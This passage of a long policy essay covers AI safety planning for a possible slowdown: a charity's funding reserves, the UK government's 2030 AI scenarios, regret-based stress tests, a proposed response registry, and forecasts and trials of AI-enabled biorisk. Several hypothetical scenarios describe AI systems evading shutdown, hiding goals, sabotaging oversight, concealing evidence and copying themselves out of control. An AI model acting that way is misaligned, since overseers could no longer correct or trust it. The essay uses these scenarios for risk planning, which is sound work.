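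Martin attributes the result mainly to voters' dislike of data centres that use a lot of energy and water, so they were not necessarily asking for AI safety. Limits on building data centres may slow AI down, but they do not require anyone to test a model or secure it. Martin also quotes a strategist at Citadel Securities who expects some projects to move to friendlier states, with delays and higher costs. Leicht fears that a crash would strengthen this kind of populism and leave less room for careful policy.

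Although their conclusions differ, Remmelt and Todd both expect people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. Remmelt thinks the opportunity would go to a broader coalition that includes artists, privacy campaigners and religious groups, and that AI safety organisations lack the experience to build one. A crash could therefore bring more restrictions on AI companies while leaving safety researchers with less influence over the content of those restrictions.

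### Preparing one organisation

A hypothetical charity tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and advises governments. It spends $4 million a year. One large foundation provides $2.4 million of this, employees of AI companies give $1 million, and donors with no connection to AI give $0.6 million. The charity's plans depend on this money continuing and on models continuing to improve. Assumption-based planning calls these load-bearing assumptions.

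In a crash, the foundation might halve its grant and the employees might stop giving, which would leave the charity with an income of $1.8 million a year. If it needed six months to cut its spending to $3 million a year, it would be short by $1.1 million in those six months and by $1.2 million in the following year. A reserve of $2.3 million, about seven months of its current spending, would cover both shortfalls. If it first replaced $1 million of the foundation's grant with money from unconnected donors, it would need only $1.55 million. It should keep the reserve in cash or short-term government bonds, since AI shares would fall just when it needed the money.

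Adding funders helps only if they are unlikely to cut their grants together. If each of five funders has an independent 15% chance of cutting its grant in a given year, the chance that all five do so is less than 1 in 10,000. If all five depend on the same shares, that chance could be as high as 15%. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). They included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have since come to share a major donor, Moskovitz. Another funder, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum and now seems to be winding down, according to Manifund.

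The charity could agree on signposts before it needs them. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Event | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Epoch's best score rises by less than 5 points in a year | Move some staff from future dangers to misuse of released models |
| Financial crash | The main funder cuts its budget, or two leading developers fail to raise money they need | Use the reserve and stop expanding |
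| Deliberate pause | Outside inspectors confirm that several leading developers have stopped large training runs | Test existing models more thoroughly and propose conditions for restarting |
| Slower adoption | Business use stays flat for a year while capability scores rise | Seek access to the models that developers use internally |

Share prices would make poor signposts because they can reverse within days. Anthropic's shares fell to 11% below their offer price on 25 November and reached a record nine days later. Even Epoch's index could mislead, because scores also stop rising when tests become too easy to separate the best models. The charity should therefore check a second measure before moving staff.

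Some of the charity's work, including tests of released models, better monitoring and a shared system for reporting incidents, would remain valuable in all four cases. Briefings that assume rapid progress would lose their value. The charity should still keep a few people working on the alignment of much more capable systems, because a plateau can end and this expertise takes years to rebuild. If the charity still had money in a slump, it could also hire researchers and rent computing power more cheaply.

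The AI safety field can protect its reputation by attaching dates, conditions and probabilities to its claims. Clark, for example, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will have built its successor by the end of 2028. If none has, Clark will have given a 40% chance to what happened, and a sceptic who had forecast 10% will have given it 90%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then put about 69% of their trust in the sceptic. Clark would lose credibility, but less than someone who had said the event was certain.

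Leicht doubts that such hedging works once people are talking about a bubble, because sceptics will present it as a retreat. He advises people whose past claims relied on rapid progress to keep quiet after a crash and return when interest recovers. This may suit a commentator who has overpromised, but the imagined charity would do better to keep publishing its test results, because legislators might be writing restrictions during the slump and would need to know what existing models can do.

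## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK government departments five shared futures to plan with. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, developed the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and published them on 15 June. The imagined charity had one budget to protect and could plan for a slowdown with a short list of events, but a government has to plan hospitals, schools, defence and employment around the same uncertain technology. Its departments' plans may conflict if each department imagines a different future.

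AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios. Security measures contain most of the harm in one but not in the other, so a slowdown would not necessarily remove the danger.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

GO-Science first used the method in 2023 to produce its first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With help from more than 70 experts, it listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five "critical" ones that were both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

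The team then tested 40 pairs of extremes to find any that made no sense together. Judging whether two outcomes can coexist is much easier than judging whether an entire future is coherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, which saves a lot of work but means that a single mistaken judgement discards a quarter of the futures. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative rather than the five most likely.

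For the 2026 set, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That brought the number of uncertainties to six, and it scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. GO-Science describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. It seems to have revised the five stories through research, workshops and peer review instead of starting again.

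| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover only the outcomes that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. AI that scores 1 for capability is still much more capable than the AI of 2026, and some malicious use remains even with a 5 for security. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn has a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

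### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and reach the limits of current designs. By 2030 AI writes nearly all software and outperforms experts wherever a computer can check the answer. It remains worse than skilled people at open-ended work, and it doesn't reliably retain what it learns on the job. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

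AI companies' shares fall in 2028, and many start-ups collapse. British growth slows for a while, but there is no recession. The surviving developers concentrate on turning existing models into products and compete on price.

AI still causes harm, but society can manage it. AI agents sometimes delete emails or documents, and criminals hijack some agents. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and new software has far fewer flaws. AI does more damage to the information environment. Hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online before elections, which is a form of the persuasion risk that OpenAI no longer tracks. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance.

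If misalignment is the dominant risk, it appears to decline in Slow Burn. Part of the decline is real, because the systems are less capable than many people had feared. But businesses also limit AI's access and autonomy for legal, social and safety reasons, which prevents some of the harm. If years with few serious incidents persuade businesses to lift those limits, incidents could increase. GO-Science adds that investment cuts hold back safety research in this scenario, and that slow progress could leave institutions "surprised" if developers later find a better design.

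Open Frontier has the same capability score, and GO-Science describes what AI can do in almost the same words. In this scenario, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, nearly match the best closed ones. Businesses switch to these cheaper models, and the leading developers lose much of their value. Britain and similar countries depend less on American companies, but Chinese systems set the standard in most regions.

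The same openness helps attackers, who can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Criminal groups and states run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and defences generally fail to keep up. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether, and rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. Because businesses use AI more widely and trust it with more, the economy gains more than in Slow Burn, but more people lose their jobs.

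The imagined charity planned to watch Epoch AI's capability index for signs of a plateau, but it could not tell these two futures apart from the index alone. It would also need to track how far open models lag behind closed ones. GO-Science puts the current lag at around three months, but points out that a given lag matters less when progress is slow. The charity would therefore do better to measure the capability gap between open and closed models, and how quickly defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers find.

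### The three faster futures

In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. People still supervise most of the work, new jobs replace many of the old ones, and the economy booms. Dangerous incidents earlier in the decade have pushed developers to make real progress on safety, which has reduced misalignment. Allied countries have agreed on shared standards, though nobody can be sure that every country follows them.

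In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and businesses use AI mainly to replace people. Only half of those replaced find new work. British unemployment rises to recession levels, while much of the profit goes abroad. The systems mostly do what their operators want, so economic disruption has displaced misalignment as the main worry.

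Take-Off begins in 2029, after AI systems have started to improve themselves rapidly. They outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, including resistance to human control. It sabotages work that could limit it. Its operators see incidents that look isolated and fixes that appear to work, so they give it control of critical systems. This is the most dangerous form of apparent decline. An official who saw fewer incidents in 2029 could not tell from the count alone whether the world was in Augmented Growth or Take-Off.

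### How quickly the first set aged

GO-Science wrote the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It later became an annex to DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. The set is dated January 2024, but the government published it only on 28 April 2025 and replaced it less than 14 months later.

| First set | Set of 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, and developers find more uses for existing models |
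| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new scenario, takes its place |

GO-Science kept the critical uncertainties almost unchanged but rewrote all the evidence behind them. The old evidence described chatbots such as those built on GPT-4, while the new evidence covers models that reason before they answer, agents that carry out long tasks, China's lead in open-weight models, and an American government that puts growth ahead of safety. ChatGPT's weekly users also rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

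In the 2023 scenarios, the lowest outcome on the capability scale for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. AI agents had already passed that point by 2026. The scenario title "AI Disappoints" was therefore dropped, and scores from the two sets of scenarios are hard to compare. In the Open Frontier scenario, for example, AI systems write nearly all software but still score 1 on the capability scale.

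The new scenarios were already becoming outdated when they were published. GO-Science reports in the introduction that METR's measure of task length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. The first date is probably a mistake for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but even then the length doubled in less than five months on average. An annex still gives a doubling time of seven months, based on research from 2025. A department could reasonably keep using the same uncertainties for several years, but it should check the evidence at least once a year.

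The revision also dropped a useful combination of high capability and low use. In the earlier set, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score above 1 scores at least 4 for adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for example because of laws or restricted access. Developers might then have dangerous systems that few people outside the companies had seen, and departments have no scenario in the current set for rehearsing that situation.

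### No likelihoods and no British policy

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Leaving them out saves departments from arguing about numbers and discourages them from preparing only for the scenario rated most likely. But a department with a plan that helps in only one scenario then has no guide to how much to spend on it. To decide, the department must still weigh the scenarios against each other, and it may do so without noticing.

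The Department of Health and Social Care, whose predecessor had planned for pandemics around a single influenza scenario, adapted the AI scenarios. It assumed high capability because it reasoned that the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It then tested its policies against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a sensible way to look for strain on the health service, but by leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the department in effect gave a slowdown no weight. It could not learn from this exercise which plans would waste money if AI progress slowed, or how hospitals would cope with the cyberattacks in Open Frontier.

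GO-Science also makes some judgements about likelihood. In its key findings, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI towards 2030, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario.

The scenarios also deliberately leave out any new action by the UK government. If a scenario already contained a law on open-weight models, nobody could use it to test whether the law was needed. But the omission makes the futures worse than they would probably be, and GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The worst case for influenza also left out countermeasures, which made it useless for judging prevention. The AI scenarios, however, come with instructions for departments to add their own policies and see what changes.

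The rule is hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario, the Five Eyes countries help to set international safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario appears to include British policy after all. A department could not easily use it to test whether Britain should join such an agreement, because Britain has already joined in the scenario.

### A stress test with three plans

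GO-Science suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also add a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. In a stress test, they try each plan in every scenario to see where it fails.

Suppose a department has a fixed budget for AI safety. Under a plan called Control, it would spend the money on studying and restraining highly capable AI. Under Defence, it would protect the public against models that criminals can already obtain. Under Split, it would do some of both. The table gives the benefit of each plan in each scenario, using invented numbers.

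| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| Defence | 40 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Split | 30 | 50 | 48 | 44 | 50 |

A plan's regret in a scenario is how far its score falls below the best plan's score. In Take-Off, the best plan scores 80 and Defence scores 10, so Defence has a regret of 70. The expected values below are based on assumed probabilities of 20% for Slow Burn, 25% for Open Frontier, 25% for Augmented Growth, 20% for Transformation Economy and 10% for Take-Off.

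| Plan | Regret in Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Worst regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 35 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30.5 |
| Defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 70 | 47.0 |
| Split | 10 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 44.3 |

A department that wants to minimise its worst-case regret would choose Split. One that wants the highest expected value would choose Defence, although Defence does very badly in Take-Off. A department that chooses Control could end up preparing for a danger that has gone, while choosing Defence might mean it stops preparing for one that remains. Compared with Defence, Split has an expected value 2.7 units lower and a worst-case regret 40 units lower.

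The department doesn't need exact probabilities to choose by expected value. If the other four scenarios keep their relative odds, Defence is best while the chance of Take-Off is below about 16%, Split is best between 16% and about 38%, and Control is best above that. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 12% can still agree on a plan. This partly answers the complaint that scenarios without probabilities can't guide spending, since a department can work out which probabilities would change its choice and argue only about those.

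Least worst regret needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. With only the health department's three, Control has a worst regret of 10, compared with 30 for Split and 70 for Defence. Control also has the highest expected value if those three keep their relative odds, so using only these scenarios makes Control the best plan by either measure.

The department's choice can also depend on a plan it rejects. Suppose an official proposes a fourth plan that scores 125 in Open Frontier and zero in every other scenario. The department rejects this plan because its worst regret is 80. But the plan raises the best score in Open Frontier, which increases Split's worst regret to 75 while Defence's stays at 70, so the department would now switch from Split to Defence.

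The results of both methods also depend on the size of the stakes. If the benefits in Take-Off were ten times as large, because people could not recover from losing control of AI, Control would rank first under both methods. A department should therefore try several sets of scores before trusting the result.

### Thousands of futures, and plans that change

Planners can't tell from five scenarios which conditions cause a plan to fail. Open Frontier, for example, combines open models with international conflict and weak defences, and a plan that fails there might survive any one of these alone. Analysts can separate the conditions with a method called robust decision making. They write a computer model of how each plan performs, run it across hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. They then improve the plans and run the model again.

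*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts planning from one forecast with robust decision making, which looks for actions that would work across many futures. With a single forecast, people who dispute it can reach gridlock, and people who accept it can end up with a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

GO-Science's six scales would give such a model 15,625 possible combinations. In the invented example, analysts might find that Defence fails only when capability is 4 or more and security is 2 or less. The department could then concentrate on how likely that is and how early it would notice. But running more combinations doesn't add knowledge, and if the analysts are wrong about how open models affect cybercrime, the same mistake could affect all 15,625 results.

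An adaptive plan starts with one course of action and sets rules in advance for changing it. Suppose the department follows Defence but spends 3 units on a core team that could switch it to Control. This plan scores 3 units less than Defence in the first four scenarios, and 60 in Take-Off if the department switches in time. Its worst regret is then 20 and its expected value is 49.3, both better than those of any of the three original plans.

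But if the department misses the signs, the adaptive plan scores only 7 in Take-Off. Its worst regret rises to 73, and its expected value falls to 44.0, below both Defence and Split. The plan has a higher expected value than Defence only if the department's chance of switching in time is above about 57%.

It might not have that chance, because the leading system in Take-Off conceals the evidence. A fall in reported incidents would therefore be a poor signpost. It would be safer to watch things that an AI system can't easily fake, such as how much AI research is done without people, and to act if developers can no longer check the system's reasoning. The core team also has to be in place before Take-Off begins in 2029.

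### A registry of responses

A department can write good rules for itself and still fail if other organisations do something incompatible. For example, a government might rely on cloud companies to cut off a rogue AI system, while those companies wait for an order from the government. Reviewers would only notice this problem by reading both plans together.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such gaps before a crisis. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would add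 to the list of scenarios.

In one scenario, an AI model copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha argues that developers' safety frameworks treat each hazard separately and so lack clear responses to cases like these.

Companies have little reason to volunteer. They would pay for slowing down or keeping spare capacity, but everyone would share the benefit. A published trigger also limits their freedom to bargain or change their minds. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

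The bond could backfire, because a company afraid of losing it could set a trigger so extreme that the company would never have to act. The authority would need enough expertise to reject such a plan. It would also have to keep some filings confidential, since a public list of when each infrastructure operator would respond might help attackers. Mengesha calls the proposal tentative and accepts that a poorly chosen trigger can do harm. Too many false alarms would damage the registry's credibility, and missed alarms would let harm build up.

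Mengesha designed the registry for emergencies, but it could also hold rules for relaxing safeguards. A company could file the evidence that would justify relaxing a safeguard, and others could check whether they were relying on it. This would partly make up for how little OpenAI and its competitors have written about when to remove protections.

### Plateau, mayhem and the missing good news

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a similar set of five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The think tank reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Like GO-Science, it chose not to assign likelihoods.

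The two endings of Plateau resemble Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but they share a history up to the result of a single training run. AI progress is slowing in 2027 when the leading company gambles on a huge training run. In one ending the run disappoints, share prices fall, and cheap AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt. In the other it succeeds, and a competitor releases an open model of similar ability. A research group breaks that model's safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. This harm comes after a jump in capability, whereas similar harm occurs in Open Frontier without one, so someone who read only the European set might conclude too quickly that a lasting plateau would be safe.

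The European scenarios also include government responses, such as a ban on publishing large models. Including them shows more fully how politicians might react to a crisis, but makes the scenarios less useful for testing whether the ban is a good idea.

Vivid stories like these can feel more probable than they are, although every added detail makes them less likely to come true as told. If a story has six events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is about 12%. It helps to use several contrasting scenarios and to ask which parts of a story a plan depends on. For example, defence against hackers is worth having whether or not a research group breaks a particular model in a particular month.

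Scenarios in which a major risk goes away are harder to find. GO-Science left benign futures out of its first set because most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require new policy. The Centre for Future Generations left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and little misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. This focus is reasonable, since dangerous futures need more preparation. But a programme will always look worth keeping if every scenario includes the threat it was built to address.

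Slow Burn and Augmented Growth partly correct this, and departments can do the rest by writing versions of the scenarios for their own fields, as GO-Science encourages. A health department could write a Slow Burn in which serious cyberattacks on hospitals had almost stopped, then ask which security programmes it would still fund. It would also have to specify why the attacks had almost stopped, because the programmes themselves might be the reason.

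## Forecasting biological risk from AI

A department can use the UK government's scenarios to find where its plan might fail, but the scenarios don't include probabilities. Forecasts do, and biological weapons are a good test of what probabilities add, because they were the leading concern about AI misuse from 2023 to 2025. The fear is that a large language model (LLM) could guide someone with little training through work that used to need an expert. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".

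Past attacks are a poor guide to the danger. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the skill. Attacks could become more common than the historical record suggests if AI supplies that skill, though the record may still be about right if it doesn't. Planners who want a numerical estimate before they know whether AI will do so have to ask people for their judgement.

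### A forecast for 2028

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on the subject. The study summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

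The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then made conditional forecasts, estimating the same probability under various assumptions, 13 of which were about what AI could do by early 2026.

| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
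| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure applies to the influenza supposition, under which safeguards cut the risk by about two thirds. It does not show how the same safeguards would affect the 1.5% risk.

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio. Its 322 questions test the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, a skill that is hard to learn from a textbook. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. But SecureBio and the institute made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey.

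The participants' figures imply that this news should have raised their estimates a great deal. A forecaster's overall estimate has to be an average of the risk if the capability arrives by early 2026 and the risk if it does not, weighted by the chance of each. If the overall estimate is 0.3% and the estimate with the capability is 1.5%, the chance of the capability arriving can be at most 20%, even if the risk without it is zero, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. A forecaster who gave both figures and then learned that the capability had arrived should have moved from 0.3% to about 1.5%. The published figures are medians, though, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs.

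One reason to hesitate before adopting the 1.5% is that forecasters asked in early 2025 to suppose that AI would soon match the best virologists might also have imagined rapid progress in everything else, including robots and AI agents. If so, part of the increase came from those other changes. A conditional forecast estimates the risk in a world where the condition holds, which can be higher than the risk the condition itself creates.

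### Safeguards before proof

At the end of 2024 the evidence still favoured the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed earlier experiments, including one in which RAND divided 45 people into groups and had them plan a biological attack. Groups that could use a language model as well as the internet did not score significantly higher than groups with the internet alone. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, the review essentially concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, however, OpenAI thought that its models were approaching a high level of risk.

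Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025. In its own trial, people who used the model scored 2.53 times as high on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons as people who did not. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at five times as high. The people without the model scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. Outsiders could not tell whether the scale went above 100% or the threshold was impossible to reach.

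Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, reports that OpenAI's measures as its models neared the High level for biology included training models to refuse dangerous requests, blocking suspicious activity, suspending accounts and, in some cases, involving the police. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

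None of them had shown that a model could do this. Acting without proof is defensible when a mistake might kill thousands of people, but the safeguards also restrict useful research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates misuse at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed for a biological weapon is also used to create a vaccine or an antidote. All three companies now vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, which should let some of that research continue.

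### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners carry out experiments, rather than just answer questions about them. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received goals and equipment but no instructions.

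The main measure was how many people completed three tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus), which together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

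The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. About 69% of the people with AI grew the cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

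Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Lack of manual skill doesn't fully explain the results, because the models also often gave participants wrong sequences and materials when they tried to assemble DNA. SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent wrong advice, according to a November 2026 digest by Homeland Security News Wire. The distinction matters for a forecast because a newer model could correct the advice much more easily than it could give a beginner manual skill.

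### Why the result is weak evidence of decline

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With just nine successes in all, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The successes were split four and five between the two groups, which is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be only about 70% confident that AI made no difference.

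Even if the trial had established with certainty that uplift was zero, it would not have shown a decline, because it measured uplift only once and no comparable earlier trial had found more. If mid-2025 models never gave beginners much practical help, earlier estimates were too high and forecasters should correct them, but the danger has not fallen.

The models have also improved since. On the virology test, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in May 2026. It also reports that beginners who took the test with AI's help scored only 28%, far below what the models could score alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a stronger effect, with beginners using AI 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet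 across eight sets of computer-based tasks. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues tested only beginners and warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Forecasters treated the trial as modest evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the result. The event they forecast was slightly broader than the earlier study's because it also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage, and it explicitly included laboratory accidents. The median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them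 the same and nine raised them.

The participants' starting forecast of 0.3% is more surprising than the small fall. By the time of this survey, AI had already matched the best team of virologists on the test, and the earlier experts' median forecast had risen to 1.5% on the condition that this happened. Perhaps the new participants thought the test less important than the earlier experts had, or perhaps people do not apply their conditional forecasts when the condition comes true. We can't tell which from these two studies because they surveyed different groups. The institute could find out by surveying the original 46 experts again.

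### Newer assessments and new forms of the threat

Developers have continued to run trials, though mostly without laboratories. The AI company Reflection tested its model Beam before release by giving beginners five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and says it did not test laboratory skill, access to materials, or whether the plans would work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

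Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model people could already download, rather than with the internet alone. This is the right comparison for deciding whether one more release increases the danger, but a poor way to track the total danger. If five successive models each gave 20% more help than the one before, each might look acceptable beside its predecessor, even though together they would multiply the help by about 2.5.

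The threat may also be changing form. Most of these trials are based on a beginner asking a chatbot for advice. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers AI agents that work with specialised biological software. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that models trained on genomes had helped to design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect *E. coli*, not people. But such design models can be fairly small, so someone could run one without the request passing through a large company's chatbot and its filters.

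Governments have begun to prepare for more than one form of the threat. In November the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will support research into medicines as well as work to prevent misuse. RAND (2026) argues that no single safeguard can stop every attacker and recommends nine measures that work together, from controls on sensitive AI tools to early warning of outbreaks. For example, cutting off materials may stop one person working alone, but a state programme can find other suppliers, and the risk of being caught may deter it more.

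### How the risk adds up over ten years

A forecast of one year's risk is of little use for estimating the risk over a decade without a forecast of how the yearly risk will change. If the risk is 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or 14.0%. If safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.4% after five years, the ten-year chance is 1 − (0.985⁵ × 0.996⁵), or 9.1%.

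| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one epidemic in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 3.0% |
| 0.4% throughout | 3.9% |
| 1.5% for five years, then 0.4% for five | 9.1% |
| 1.5% throughout | 14.0% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The institute's participants forecast only a single year, the 0.4% and 1.5% rest on different assumptions, and the calculation treats the years as independent.

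It still shows how much delay raises the risk. If the safeguards arrived after four years instead of five, the ten-year chance would be 8.1%, a full percentage point lower. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build and test, so governments would have to start before the danger is undeniable.

A single ten-year figure does not show whether the yearly risk rose or fell, because the order of the years makes no difference to the total. If the yearly risk rose from 0.4% to 1.5% because a government let its safeguards lapse, the chance over the decade would be 9.1%, the same as if the risk had fallen from 1.5% to 0.4%. But a planner at the end of the decade would face nearly four times the yearly risk in the first case as in the second.

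In late 2026, the safeguards considered in the study are only partly in place. They included keeping the most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protecting models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Developers have improved protection against jailbreaks, but people can download models that are only a few months behind the best. The study also assumed that major economies would require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bill with support from both American parties to make screening compulsory, and by November the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. An attacker could still order from suppliers in other countries, unless those countries have similar rules. The study's 0.4% estimate is therefore too optimistic for the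 present.

### Choosing which questions to ask

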